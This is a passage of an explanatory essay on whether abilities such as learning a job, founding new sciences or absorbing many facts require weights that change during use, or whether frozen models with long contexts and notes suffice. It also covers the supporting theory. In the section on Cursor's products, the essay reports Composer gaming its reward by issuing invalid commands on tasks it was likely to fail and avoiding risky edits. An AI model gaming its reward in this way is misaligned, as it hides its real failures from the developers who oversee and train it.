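# Capabilities that only an AI with online learning could have: the claims and how to test them

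## Where an AI system can store what it learns

In current discussions of AI, online learning means lasting changes to a system's weights from its own experience while people are using it. The weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training sets them before release, and in most products they do not change afterward. A model whose weights stay fixed during use is called frozen, but it can still read new text that the user supplies and keep notes for later. Some researchers claim that certain abilities are possible only if the weights keep changing. Others expect that a frozen model with enough text and good notes could have the same abilities.

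Continual learning is a wider term. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and counts written notes as one way to do so. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, reserves "learning" for changes to the weights, so a chatbot with a database of notes about its user has not really learned anything. The wide sense is more useful for comparing frozen systems with changing ones, because under the narrow sense a system with frozen weights cannot learn by definition.

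Learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from data, has its own definition of "online learning", in which a learner faces a sequence of rounds. In round t it commits to a rule w_t, sees the outcome and incurs a loss ℓ_t(w_t). Its regret after T rounds is Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min_w Σ ℓ_t(w), the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best single rule in hindsight. The definition doesn't specify where the learner stores its information, so a frozen model that reads a growing transcript of past rounds can have low regret, and count as a good online learner in this sense, even though its weights never change.

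If some abilities need weight changes, giving a frozen model room for more text will not supply them, and testing a frozen model before release will not reveal them. In a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan warned that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single static base model and do not suit models that change. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi similarly said at Davos that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after deployment. A growing file of notes can also change a frozen model's behaviour after testing, but a tester can read the notes, delete them, or reload them with the same weights.

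### Weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token with a forward pass. Each token in the input becomes a list of numbers, the lists go through a fixed number of layers in sequence, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. The fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass, so for a longer chain of reasoning it has to write text and read it back in later passes.

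Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The developer gives the network a passage and checks what probability p it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is L = −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The gradient ∇L is a list of how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Every weight is then moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, using the update w ← w − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of step, with a score for the model's own output (the reward) in place of a known next token.

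Suppose an assistant helps the engineers at a water plant. One of them tells it the fact that pump 7 now shuts off at 40 bar instead of 50. Over the following months, the assistant also practices the skill of predicting from pressure curves whether a seal is about to fail. It looks at hundreds of curves and finds out later whether its predictions were right.

To put the fact into the weights, a developer trains the network on sentences that contain it, usually in several wordings. Each training step raises the probability of "40" after similar words. This shifts a great many weights slightly, and those weights serve other facts too, so the fact has no separate location. It lasts until later training overwrites it. The model can recall it without a search, because a forward pass on a question about pump 7 gives "40" a high probability. The developer trains the skill into the weights in the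 same way, using curves paired with what happened to the seals, which changes how the layers process a curve. Nobody has to describe what a failing seal looks like, and the learned judgement takes up no room in the model's input.

### Context and the KV cache

The context is the text and other input that the model can read when it produces its next output. At each layer, the network multiplies the numbers for each token by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To draw information from earlier tokens, the layer compares the current token's query q with each earlier key k_j, turns the scores q·k_j/√d into proportions that add up to one (d is the length of the vectors), and adds up the values in those proportions. Later text does not change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

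The stored keys and values take up a lot of memory. A model with 80 layers that keeps eight keys and eight values per token at each layer, each a list of 128 two-byte numbers, needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or about 330 gigabytes for a million tokens. Even so, developers have raised the number of tokens a model can hold. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold roughly two million, or about 25 novels according to Transformer.

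When the engineer types the sentence about pump 7, the model immediately stores its keys and values in the cache. A later question about the pump produces queries that match those keys, and the corresponding values supply the "40" in the answer. No training takes place. The fact lasts until the conversation ends or the software drops or summarises the older text, and it is not available in other conversations.

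For the skill, the engineer can paste in fifty old curves with their outcomes and ask about the fifty-first. A frozen model often does better when its context includes such examples. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. The cache holds the examples and any pattern the layers extracted from them, but the layers themselves don't change, so the improvement is lost when the context is cleared.

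### External memory

External memory consists of notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context. Chatbot memory features work this way. Claude's record of past chats, for example, sits in a separate database that the model can consult. Retrieval-augmented generation, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2020, searches a database for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input.

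The note "pump 7: shut-off now 40 bar" will last as long as the file does, and the plant can give it to a newer model. Retrieving the note is less certain. A search for "pump 7" will find it, but a question about why line 3 loses pressure at night may depend on the pump without naming it, and then the search has to find the note without that name. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model also cannot fit arbitrarily many retrieved documents or notes into its context, however large the database is.

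To store a skill in a file, the assistant has to put it in another form. It might write down advice (a slow sag after start-up often means a worn seal), save past cases to look at again, or write a program that measures the sag. The program matters most for the argument about frozen models, because code can record a procedure exactly and the assistant can run it without any change to the weights. The file can't hold a skill that the assistant can neither describe nor program, unless the saved cases are enough to reproduce it.

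Some methods lie between these stores. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to the base weights, which stay fixed. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million numbers; a LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds the product of two thin matrices that together have 262,144. An adapter that keeps changing during use counts as online learning, even though the base weights don't change. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that updates its weights during use when it receives surprising input, while the larger core stays frozen. Other researchers compress a long KV cache into fewer keys and values. Some do this by gradient descent, which trains the keys and values while the network stays frozen. In context distillation, the developer moves material from the context into the weights by training the model to give, without a certain text in its context, the predictions it gave with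 that text.

### Why developers freeze released models

The oldest reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because old and new tasks share the same weights. A step of gradient descent on new material changes the loss on old material by roughly −η ∇L_old·∇L_new. The old task therefore improves when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, barely changes when they are at right angles, and gets worse when they oppose each other. Training on a mixture lets each kind of material correct the damage done by the rest, but months of training on only pressure curves would provide no such correction.

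Sources disagree about how serious this is for large models. Transformer describes the loss as sudden and complete, as inevitable now as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions evidence that larger language models may forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. In the studies it cites, wider networks forgot less, partly because their gradients for different tasks were closer to perpendicular, and prior training on broad data also reduced forgetting. Some of the lost performance can also be recovered fairly easily by retraining the output layers, because the early layers often keep the information.

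The essay makes the stronger case about planned training. Its evidence applies less well to a model that learns from whatever its users happen to do, because in planned training engineers choose the data for each stage and often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reverse problem, called loss of plasticity, occurs when earlier training makes a network slower to learn later tasks. Standard techniques such as weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero, reduce it.

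Even a network that forgot nothing would need a way to choose what to learn. An engineer who ends a conversation with "thanks" may have fixed the pump or given up on it, so the word doesn't show whether the model's advice worked. Users can also mislead a model deliberately, and the magazine Transformer notes that bad actors could easily teach racism to a model that updated on all feedback. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that current methods still depend on people to supply neatly packaged data. He added that when several learning systems run together, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

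Giving each user a separate copy of the weights would also be expensive, because a single shared copy can serve thousands of users at once. Each copy of a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, before counting the extra memory that training needs. Adapters make personal versions far cheaper, though Transformer describes them as too small for large changes of skill. Frozen weights also let a developer be sure that customers are getting the model it tested before release. If the weights change every day, the developer has to test every day or trust that the differences do not matter.

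### Products that retrain on their users

Some companies accept these drawbacks. The best-documented case is Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. Cursor first applied the method to Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. The company released new versions throughout the day and trained the model on which suggestions people accepted. The September 2025 version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

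*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. In trials that gave different users different versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

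Composer also learned unwanted behaviours from the feedback. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward. Success is comparatively easy to measure in coding, so these failures suggest that a good learning signal would be harder to get in other fields.

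This is a coarse form of online learning. Each version is frozen while it serves users, and the reward combines reactions from the whole user population, so the process is much better for learning skills than facts. A programmer who tells Composer on Monday where the test files are has no reason to expect Tuesday's version to have that information. The trials also don't show whether the weights had to change, because Cursor reports no comparison with a frozen Composer that had notes drawn from the same feedback.

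It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its newest model in November was Grok 4.7. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a long run of reinforcement learning before release and does not mention retraining on live feedback. In July, Cursor had said in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' exchanges with coding agents, so data from users also reaches the weights this way, but only in a later model.

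The startup Trajectory sells retraining as a service. It adapts an openly available model to a customer's work and periodically retrains it on failures that occur in use. For Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, these failures are conversations that the assistant had to pass to a human, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). By November 2026 the legal-software company Harvey and the finance company Rogo were also using the platform, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. In law or finance no test suite can determine whether an answer was good, so Trajectory has lawyers and other specialists define the criteria. The company says the retrained models work closer to the level of experienced professionals, but so far this has not been independently confirmed.

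## The abilities said to need online learning

Cursor and Trajectory retrain their models on users' work because they expect better results, but a frozen model with good notes might be able to catch up. Several researchers and commentators believe that it could not do so for some abilities, and their examples range from editing a podcast to founding new sciences.

### Learning a job by practice

Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, explained in an essay why he expected AI to transform the economy later than many of his guests did. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools out of language models to clean up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write, and he rated the models five out of ten at this work. A human editor might start at the same level but would improve over the following months by noticing small things about the show and its audience.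 The models stayed at five, and rewording their instructions produced nothing like that improvement.

He means the ability to learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does. He gave even odds that AI would have it by 2032. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the podcast several months later.

Patel compares the problem to learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose a teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong, as instructions for the next student, who has never played. Nobody will learn to play Charlie Parker's music from these instructions, however good they become. Patel thinks users who improve a model's prompt are like this teacher. Much of a skill is tacit, meaning that the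 person who has it can't fully put it into words, so a written summary loses it. He also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted that the comparison was fair, because the teacher of a frozen model can send in exactly the same student as many times as necessary, with tools and up to millions of tokens of instructions. He was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. To keep the improvement in the code from being lost, he suggested writing the reason for it in a comment, as human programmers do.

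One of Patel's own examples also supports the view that a model can learn from its context alone. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, and he rewrote them. After that it began to make good ones, but it lost this sense of his style when the session ended. The model had picked up the style from its context without any change to its weights, so if he had saved the whole exchange and loaded it the next day, the same model would have been in the same state. His argument is stronger for six months of work, when the exchanges no longer fit into the context and someone has to decide what to leave out.

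### New sciences and improvement without a teacher

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that people who discuss continual learning usually have too small a problem in mind. Longer contexts and better notes help a model keep track of information, but he was more interested in how a learner acquires new ways of thinking about the world. His main example was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that began with random weights and reached expert level in chess and Go by playing against itself. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for changing the weights so that later moves are better. What it learns builds on what it learned before, and this can continue for millions of games.

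Byrnes imagines putting a giant textbook into the context of a frozen language model, on a science wildly different from anything in the model's training data. He says the model would "absolutely not" be able to understand the science, criticise it and add to it. He thinks a language model can use a set of concepts fluently only if its training data used nearly all of them properly many times, so that they are already in the weights. The model may be able to repeat a definition from the textbook, but he expects it to fail when it has to work with many unfamiliar concepts that depend on one another.

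Byrnes then extends the example to a whole population. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" for the powerful AI he expects soon. Byrnes supposes that this country is sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. Human geniuses would have developed new sciences and schools of philosophy by the end. He doesn't believe frozen language models could do that, however long their contexts were, because their later work would depend on concepts that none of them had in their weights. He thinks future language models might well match the humans if the period were only one minute.

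Byrnes was arguing against Amodei's suggestion to Patel in February 2026 that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses. Amodei didn't know for sure and allowed that there might be gaps. He described learning in context as "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with human learning on the job, and said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. Longer contexts were one way to fill any gaps. He saw no obstacle to them in principle, though they would take engineering work to train models on longer texts and store the KV cache when people use them. Patel replied that context lengths had barely grown in about two years and that users report worse results when the context gets very long. Amodei attributed the worse results to models being served with longer contexts than they were trained on.

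The two men were partly answering different questions. Amodei was discussing AI that does existing jobs and can consult people and the internet, and he made no claim about AI sealed off for a century. The two cases also differ greatly in scale. If a million tokens is a week of reading, as he estimates, 100 years is about 5.2 billion tokens for each genius. A model whose KV cache takes 330 kilobytes per token would need about 1.7 petabytes to hold that many tokens, before any summarising.

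Byrnes's remaining example is about improving beyond any teacher. A deep Q-network is a program that learns to play Atari games from the score alone, with no expert to copy. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a deep Q-network's moves over a million steps as it gets better at Breakout. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it continue playing. Byrnes expects it to copy the moves of a player at some level of skill, but not to keep improving as the original would. To improve, the frozen copy would have to reproduce the effect of all the weight changes the original makes as it learns, using only the temporary numbers it computes while running. He doubts this can work over millions of steps, even if the model writes out long chains of reasoning, and he finds the published attempts unconvincing.

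Byrnes thinks these abilities require changing weights, but that changing weights are probably not enough for language models, so he is not recommending weight updates for them. He expects that a closed group of language models training on their own output would fail to invent useful concepts and absorb them. If a language model with weight updates failed to found a new science, that would therefore not be evidence for or against his view.

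### Large bodies of facts and a changing world

Other proposals come from people building the systems. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin founded Engram, a startup that wants to train a company's knowledge into a model's weights. *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes their aim as a model that knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. This would require absorbing many new facts so that each one affects every answer to which it is relevant. That ability is a serious candidate, although the founders have a product to sell.

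The case for storing facts in weights is that retrieval can miss relevant ones. At the water plant, a search could miss the note on pump 7 because the question didn't name the pump. Among 10,000 facts there are about 50 million pairs, any of which might matter together, so nobody can write down all the connections in advance. But at 20 tokens each, 10,000 facts take up only 200,000 tokens, and a model with a million-token context can read them all without a search. The claim is therefore most plausible for a company whose records are much too long for the context, or if models turn out to connect facts in their context less well than facts in their weights.

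Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their argument is more general and, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, starts from a "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating the approximation. If this is right, no amount of training before release will be enough. But the hypothesis does not by itself show that the updates have to be in the weights, since a model with frozen weights can also keep updating its notes. Sutton and Javed would also need to show that notes are too small, or the wrong kind of storage, for what the agent has to learn.

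Few of these people have described a full test of their claims, but their arguments imply what kind of result would count against each claim.

| Ability | Who proposed it | Why weights might be necessary | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, criticising and extending a new science from a textbook in context | Byrnes | A model can use concepts fluently only after training has put them into the weights | A frozen model finds errors in the textbook and solves problems beyond it |
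| Inventing new fields in a sealed population over 100 years | Byrnes | Later discoveries depend on concepts that the original weights lack | Frozen models with no outside help keep producing sound new fields as their own literature grows |
| Improving over millions of moves beyond any teacher | Byrnes | A frozen network cannot reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes | A frozen agent with only its own record of play keeps improving past every example it has seen |
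| Learning a job or an instrument by practice | Patel | Written summaries lose tacit knowledge | A frozen assistant with notes improves over six months as much as a good new employee |
| Absorbing many facts so that they inform everything else | Biderman and Lin | A note helps only when the system finds it | A frozen model with the same documents does equally well on questions that depend on several unnamed facts |
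| Acting well in a world too complex to learn in advance | Sutton and Javed | Any fixed approximation will be wrong somewhere | A frozen agent with notes keeps pace with an updating agent of the same size as conditions change |

The sealed century would take too long to run, even at computer speed, so a test would have to use a smaller world and a shorter time. The example of the textbook is more useful in practice. Byrnes doubts that the sealed population would make progress largely because he doubts that a frozen model could master the unfamiliar science in the textbook. If a frozen model did master it, he would need another reason to think that the population would get stuck.

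### The case for notes and longer contexts

The main opposing view, sometimes called prosaic continual learning, is that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, without any theoretical breakthrough. In this approach, the model finishes a task and then writes short notes, such as "this company prefers German", which go into the context of every later session. It also saves to disk a longer record of what it did and learned, and the short notes include where to find it.

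The notes would take a fairly long time to fill the context. Suppose the model has a context of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other 500,000 tokens would last 50 days. Ten thousand tokens a day is a generous allowance, since few employees memorise thousands of words every day. With 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. Before the space ran out, the developer would probably have released a new model, which could shorten the old notes and might have a longer context.

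Supporters say the memory features of current products often disappoint because good notes are hard to write. A model has to work out which of the things it knows came from the session and which any copy of it would know anyway, then predict how a later copy will understand the note. Developers could train models to do this better. A model would finish a task and write its notes m, and a fresh copy would use them on several more tasks. The reward would be R = Σ s_i − λ|m|, where s_i is the score on task i, |m| is the length of the notes and λ sets the penalty for length. Most of the new tasks would resemble the old one, but some would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes. The proposer had only sketched this method and had not tested it.

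Programming is the best everyday example. A new engineer may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model can read it into its context. Amodei told Patel that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, and most other jobs have nothing similar. Amodei thought a capable enough model could make up for this. To learn Patel's taste in video editing, it could study his old interviews and their edit history, read what viewers wrote about them, and question him and his staff. Their disagreement therefore depends a good deal on how much of a job's knowledge a model could read or learn by asking, which probably differs between jobs.

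*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this approach to building aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. One reason to doubt the approach, according to the essay, is that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, while weight updates could form new ones. It likens a frozen model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new memories and has to rely on a diary.

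The prosaic view partly concedes this point. Its supporters say that notes give a model the right information, but that the model becomes more intelligent only when the developer trains the next version. They can reply that this is enough for most companies, particularly if new versions appear every few months. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path that AI is now on, and that solving it will eventually produce a new type of AI. Neither position depends on a frozen model being able to found new sciences in a sealed building.

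Forecasts from AI companies about continual learning don't establish whether these abilities need online learning. Transformer reported that Amodei called the problem "not as difficult as it seems" in August 2025, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Continual learning in the wide sense includes longer contexts and better notes, so a company could solve it without changing any weights. Such a solution would be evidence against the need for online learning.

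### Having an ability and acquiring it

All of the proposals need more careful wording, because anyone can stop an online learner and copy it. Let θ_t be the learner's weights at time t and m_t its context and notes. For a new input x, the function f(θ_t, m_t, x) gives the probability of each possible output. A frozen copy with the same weights, context and notes computes the same function, so its output probabilities match the learner's at time t. If the learner can diagnose a failing seal at noon, a copy made at noon can too. The copy will lack only what the learner learns after noon.

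The claim must therefore be about acquiring an ability. Byrnes remarks that no context window could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, into GPT-5. That may well be true, and the example shows that training can add things that context can't. But GPT-5's weights are fixed while people use it, so the example doesn't show that GPT-5 needs changing weights to do what it does. Byrnes himself distinguishes having an ability from acquiring it, using the example of a man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning in between, at least in a way that would extend to the years Joe might spend building a field that nobody has written about.

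Long tasks complicate the argument slightly. A learner that takes a year to prove a theorem may change its weights many times during that year, and a copy frozen early in the year may not be able to prove it. In that case the task includes learning, and the ability to do it is partly an ability to acquire other abilities.

To be testable, a claim that an ability needs online learning must specify the starting weights. Suppose an updating system and a frozen system both start with weights θ_0, which do not yet give them ability A, and then receive the same experience E. The separation claim is that the updating system can score at least s on A, while every frozen system with those weights scores below s, whatever notes and tools it uses within a budget B. Without a common θ_0, a developer could trivially refute the claim by training a model on the subject beforehand and then freezing it.

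Such a claim is much easier to refute than to confirm because it covers every frozen system. A single frozen system that succeeds would refute it, but even after a hundred failures, somebody might still find a better way of taking notes that lets one succeed.

### How strong is the claim?

People who say that a frozen model "can't" learn something may mean four quite different things.

The strongest claim is that no frozen system of any design could acquire the ability. Byrnes does not go that far. He accepts that an ideal imitator could reproduce a deep Q-network's learning if it used Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable explanation of its observations and that no real computer can carry out. A frozen language model could also write a program that trains a second network, and then consult that network. The language model's own weights would stay fixed,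 but the whole system would contain weights that change through experience. Byrnes would say that the program is then doing the learning. Anyone who makes the strongest claim has to rule out such cases.

Some claims cover only a particular architecture. Byrnes's main argument, for example, is about what a trained transformer can compute with fixed weights. A frozen system of another design could succeed without refuting that argument, and so could a system that trains a second network.

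It's also possible that a frozen system could acquire the ability, but only with an unreasonable amount of compute or memory. In a standard transformer each new token is compared with all the earlier ones, so a text of N tokens requires about N²/2 comparisons, and a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that the KV cache also grows, while weights stay the same size however much a system trains into them. Updating takes resources too, including compute for the gradients and storage for a separate set of changed weights for each customer. A claim of this kind therefore needs to state a resource limit and how much each system would use, and it may stop being true when either becomes more efficient. Byrnes sometimes seems to have this kind of claim in mind, as when he calls running the updates the only "practical"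 way to learn their result.

The most modest claim is that present models lack the ability. Patel's experience with his podcast tools supports this for the models of mid-2025, but not much more, because he tested only the models and methods he had. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Zvi reprints, agreed that learning on the job is useful but considered the shortfall a matter of degree. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. He said current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but were improving at both.

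If an ordinary frozen transformer learned the unfamiliar science from its textbook, that would refute the claims about present models, transformers and all frozen systems. It would not refute the claim about cost if the learning took a billion dollars' worth of computing. If the transformer failed, that would directly support only the claim about present models.

### Online updates and periodic retraining

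Even if an ability requires the weights to change, they might not have to change during use. A developer can collect a model's experience for some weeks, train a new version on it and release that version frozen. Cursor did this with Composer on a shorter cycle, about every five hours. In a comment that Zvi also reprints, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the forecast *AI 2027*, described a gradual path in which developers add a round of training every week, then every day, and later replace this makeshift method with something more elegant. Supporters of prosaic continual learning say that if the time between versions shrank to an hour, their scheme would be indistinguishable from continual learning with weight updates.

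How much an AI loses without online learning depends on whether its learning can be delayed until the next retraining. An assistant that predicts seal failures may lose little by learning from Monday's mistakes on Friday. A system doing research may lose a great deal if it needs one new idea in order to think of the next, because it has to be retrained after each idea. Retraining every 50 days allows 730 rounds in a century, compared with about 175,000 on a five-hour cycle. Byrnes's game-playing examples involve millions of steps, although the number of steps an ability requires would also depend on how much a system learns from each one.

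Developers can also try to train skills into a model before anyone needs them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. He found it odd that people who expect a humanlike learner soon are enthusiastic about this, since such a learner could pick up Excel at work. Training in advance can remove the need for online learning where the developer knows what a job will require, but not where the job depends on a science that doesn't exist yet.

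A fair test of online learning therefore needs a periodically retrained system alongside the frozen one. If the retrained system does as well as one that updates continuously, the ability may require weight updates, but not during use. The members of the sealed population would have to do the retraining themselves, because outside engineers who chose the data and trained each new version would be helping them.

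## What theory allows a frozen model to learn

Researchers have proved that a language model with fixed weights and unlimited memory can run any program, including one that trains another network. This disproves the claim that no frozen system of any design could acquire a given ability. Claims about transformers, or about how much computation learning requires, are harder to judge because most of the relevant theorems cover networks far simpler than the ones people use.

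### Attention as gradient descent

Suppose someone wants to predict a number y from an input x with a linear rule, y = Wx, and has N examples (x_i, y_i). The average squared error is L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wx_i − y_i)². If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent changes it to (η/N) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for a new input x_q becomes

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q).

An attention layer can compute this sum without any training. Linear attention, the simplest case, adds up each value times its score, Σ v_i (k_i · q), without turning the scores into proportions. If the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i and the query is x_q, this is the formula above apart from the constant η/N, which the layer's weights can supply. A frozen layer with the examples in its context therefore makes the same prediction as a linear model that has taken one training step on them.

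The examples (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule y = 2x. With η = 0.4, the prediction is (0.4/2)(2×1 + 4×2)x_q = 2x_q, so a single step finds the correct slope of 2. A smaller η needs more steps. With η = 0.1, each step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the slope rises from 0 to 0.5 after one step and to about 1.53 after five.

The frozen weights also fix the step size η. If the examples are (x, y) = (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule is still y = 2x, but η = 0.4 now gives a slope of 8 instead of 2. A learner that could adjust η would avoid this mistake.

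*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the construction and tested whether ordinary training would produce it. The researchers trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with a new hidden rule and most often with ten examples of ten input numbers each. On 10,000 further tasks, the layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent. Its weights also matched the construction, after a correction for scale. On larger inputs than those used in training, both the layer and the gradient descent step quickly lost accuracy, as in the example with a slope of 8.

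A network with K such layers can take K steps of gradient descent. In experiments, trained five-layer networks did better than five steps of plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was weaker for networks with softmax attention, which language models use. Von Oswald and colleagues studied only small networks and simple regression problems, and they expect their account to explain a limited part of what larger models do.

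Byrnes accepts this work as evidence that context can imitate a small number of weight updates, but he doubts that it can imitate a large number. The deep Q-network in his example changes its weights over a million steps, while a network with 80 layers could take at most 80 steps in one forward pass by this method. Some layers may also be needed for other computation. For example, when each x and its y arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network achieved only one step of gradient descent, apparently because the first layer had to join each x to its y.

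The method also extends to curves. If an ordinary neural network m first transforms each input, attention can take gradient steps on the error of W·m(x). A trained transformer learned sine waves this way from examples in its context. Only W changes with the examples, and the features that m computes come from earlier training, so this mechanism can combine old features in new ways but can't create new ones. This result makes Byrnes's worry about unfamiliar concepts more precise, but it doesn't prove him right, because a new science might need only new combinations of old features and a language model may have other mechanisms.

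### Context as a change of weights

A more general result covers any text and any kind of attention. In a transformer, each layer passes the output of attention to a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for a token when a certain text is missing from the context, and a + δ the output when it is present. The MLP then computes Wa without the text and W(a + δ) with it.

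Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that changing W can have exactly the same effect as adding the text. The required change ΔW has to satisfy (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), and the smallest one that does is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². ΔW is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. For example, suppose W multiplies the first number in a list by 2 and the second by 3, and the text changes a from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The MLP's first step then gives (2, 3) instead of (2, 0). The formula gives a ΔW that adds three times the first number to the second output, so the changed weights turn the original (1, 0) into (2, 3) without the text.

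The theorem requires only that a is not zero. For a full stack of layers with skip connections, which carry each layer's input past it, the equivalent change also includes an added vector. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs with the text and with the changed weights agreed to within about one millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the more complicated MLP in Google's Gemma models, provided none of its intermediate values is zero.

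This equivalence is weaker evidence of learning than it may seem, because it holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions to a matrix fits that description if you choose a suitable loss. Their experiment on linear regression is better evidence. In it, the implicit changes and actual training on the same examples reduced the error by similar amounts and moved the weights in similar directions.

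A text also doesn't generally correspond to one lasting update. ΔW depends on a, which is different for each token, so the next token needs a different change. The researchers approximated these changes with one fixed matrix, which they fitted to the changes for up to 100 different inputs. In a one-layer network trained on regression, fitting the matrix to more inputs made it work better on new ones. This approximation could help move a text into the weights, but it also shows that reading a text and training on it are still different operations.

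For a given token, every text has an equivalent change of weights. People who think weight updates are necessary would ask whether every useful change of weights also has an equivalent text. Many changes have none, because the weights have far more possible settings than there are texts of a million tokens. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million tokens carry at most about two megabytes, while seventy billion weights at two bytes each hold 140 gigabytes.

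That calculation is less conclusive than it seems, because an online learner's weights can't be set freely. They are determined by its starting weights, its learning rule and its experience. If all the experience fits into the context, a frozen model has the same information and only has to compute what the learner would have computed. Once the experience runs to billions of tokens, the frozen model also has to select what to leave out, as Patel's assistant did when it summarised a session.

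### Running any program from a prompt

A frozen model could carry out all of that computation with enough time and memory. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can perform any step-by-step calculation, and a universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine.

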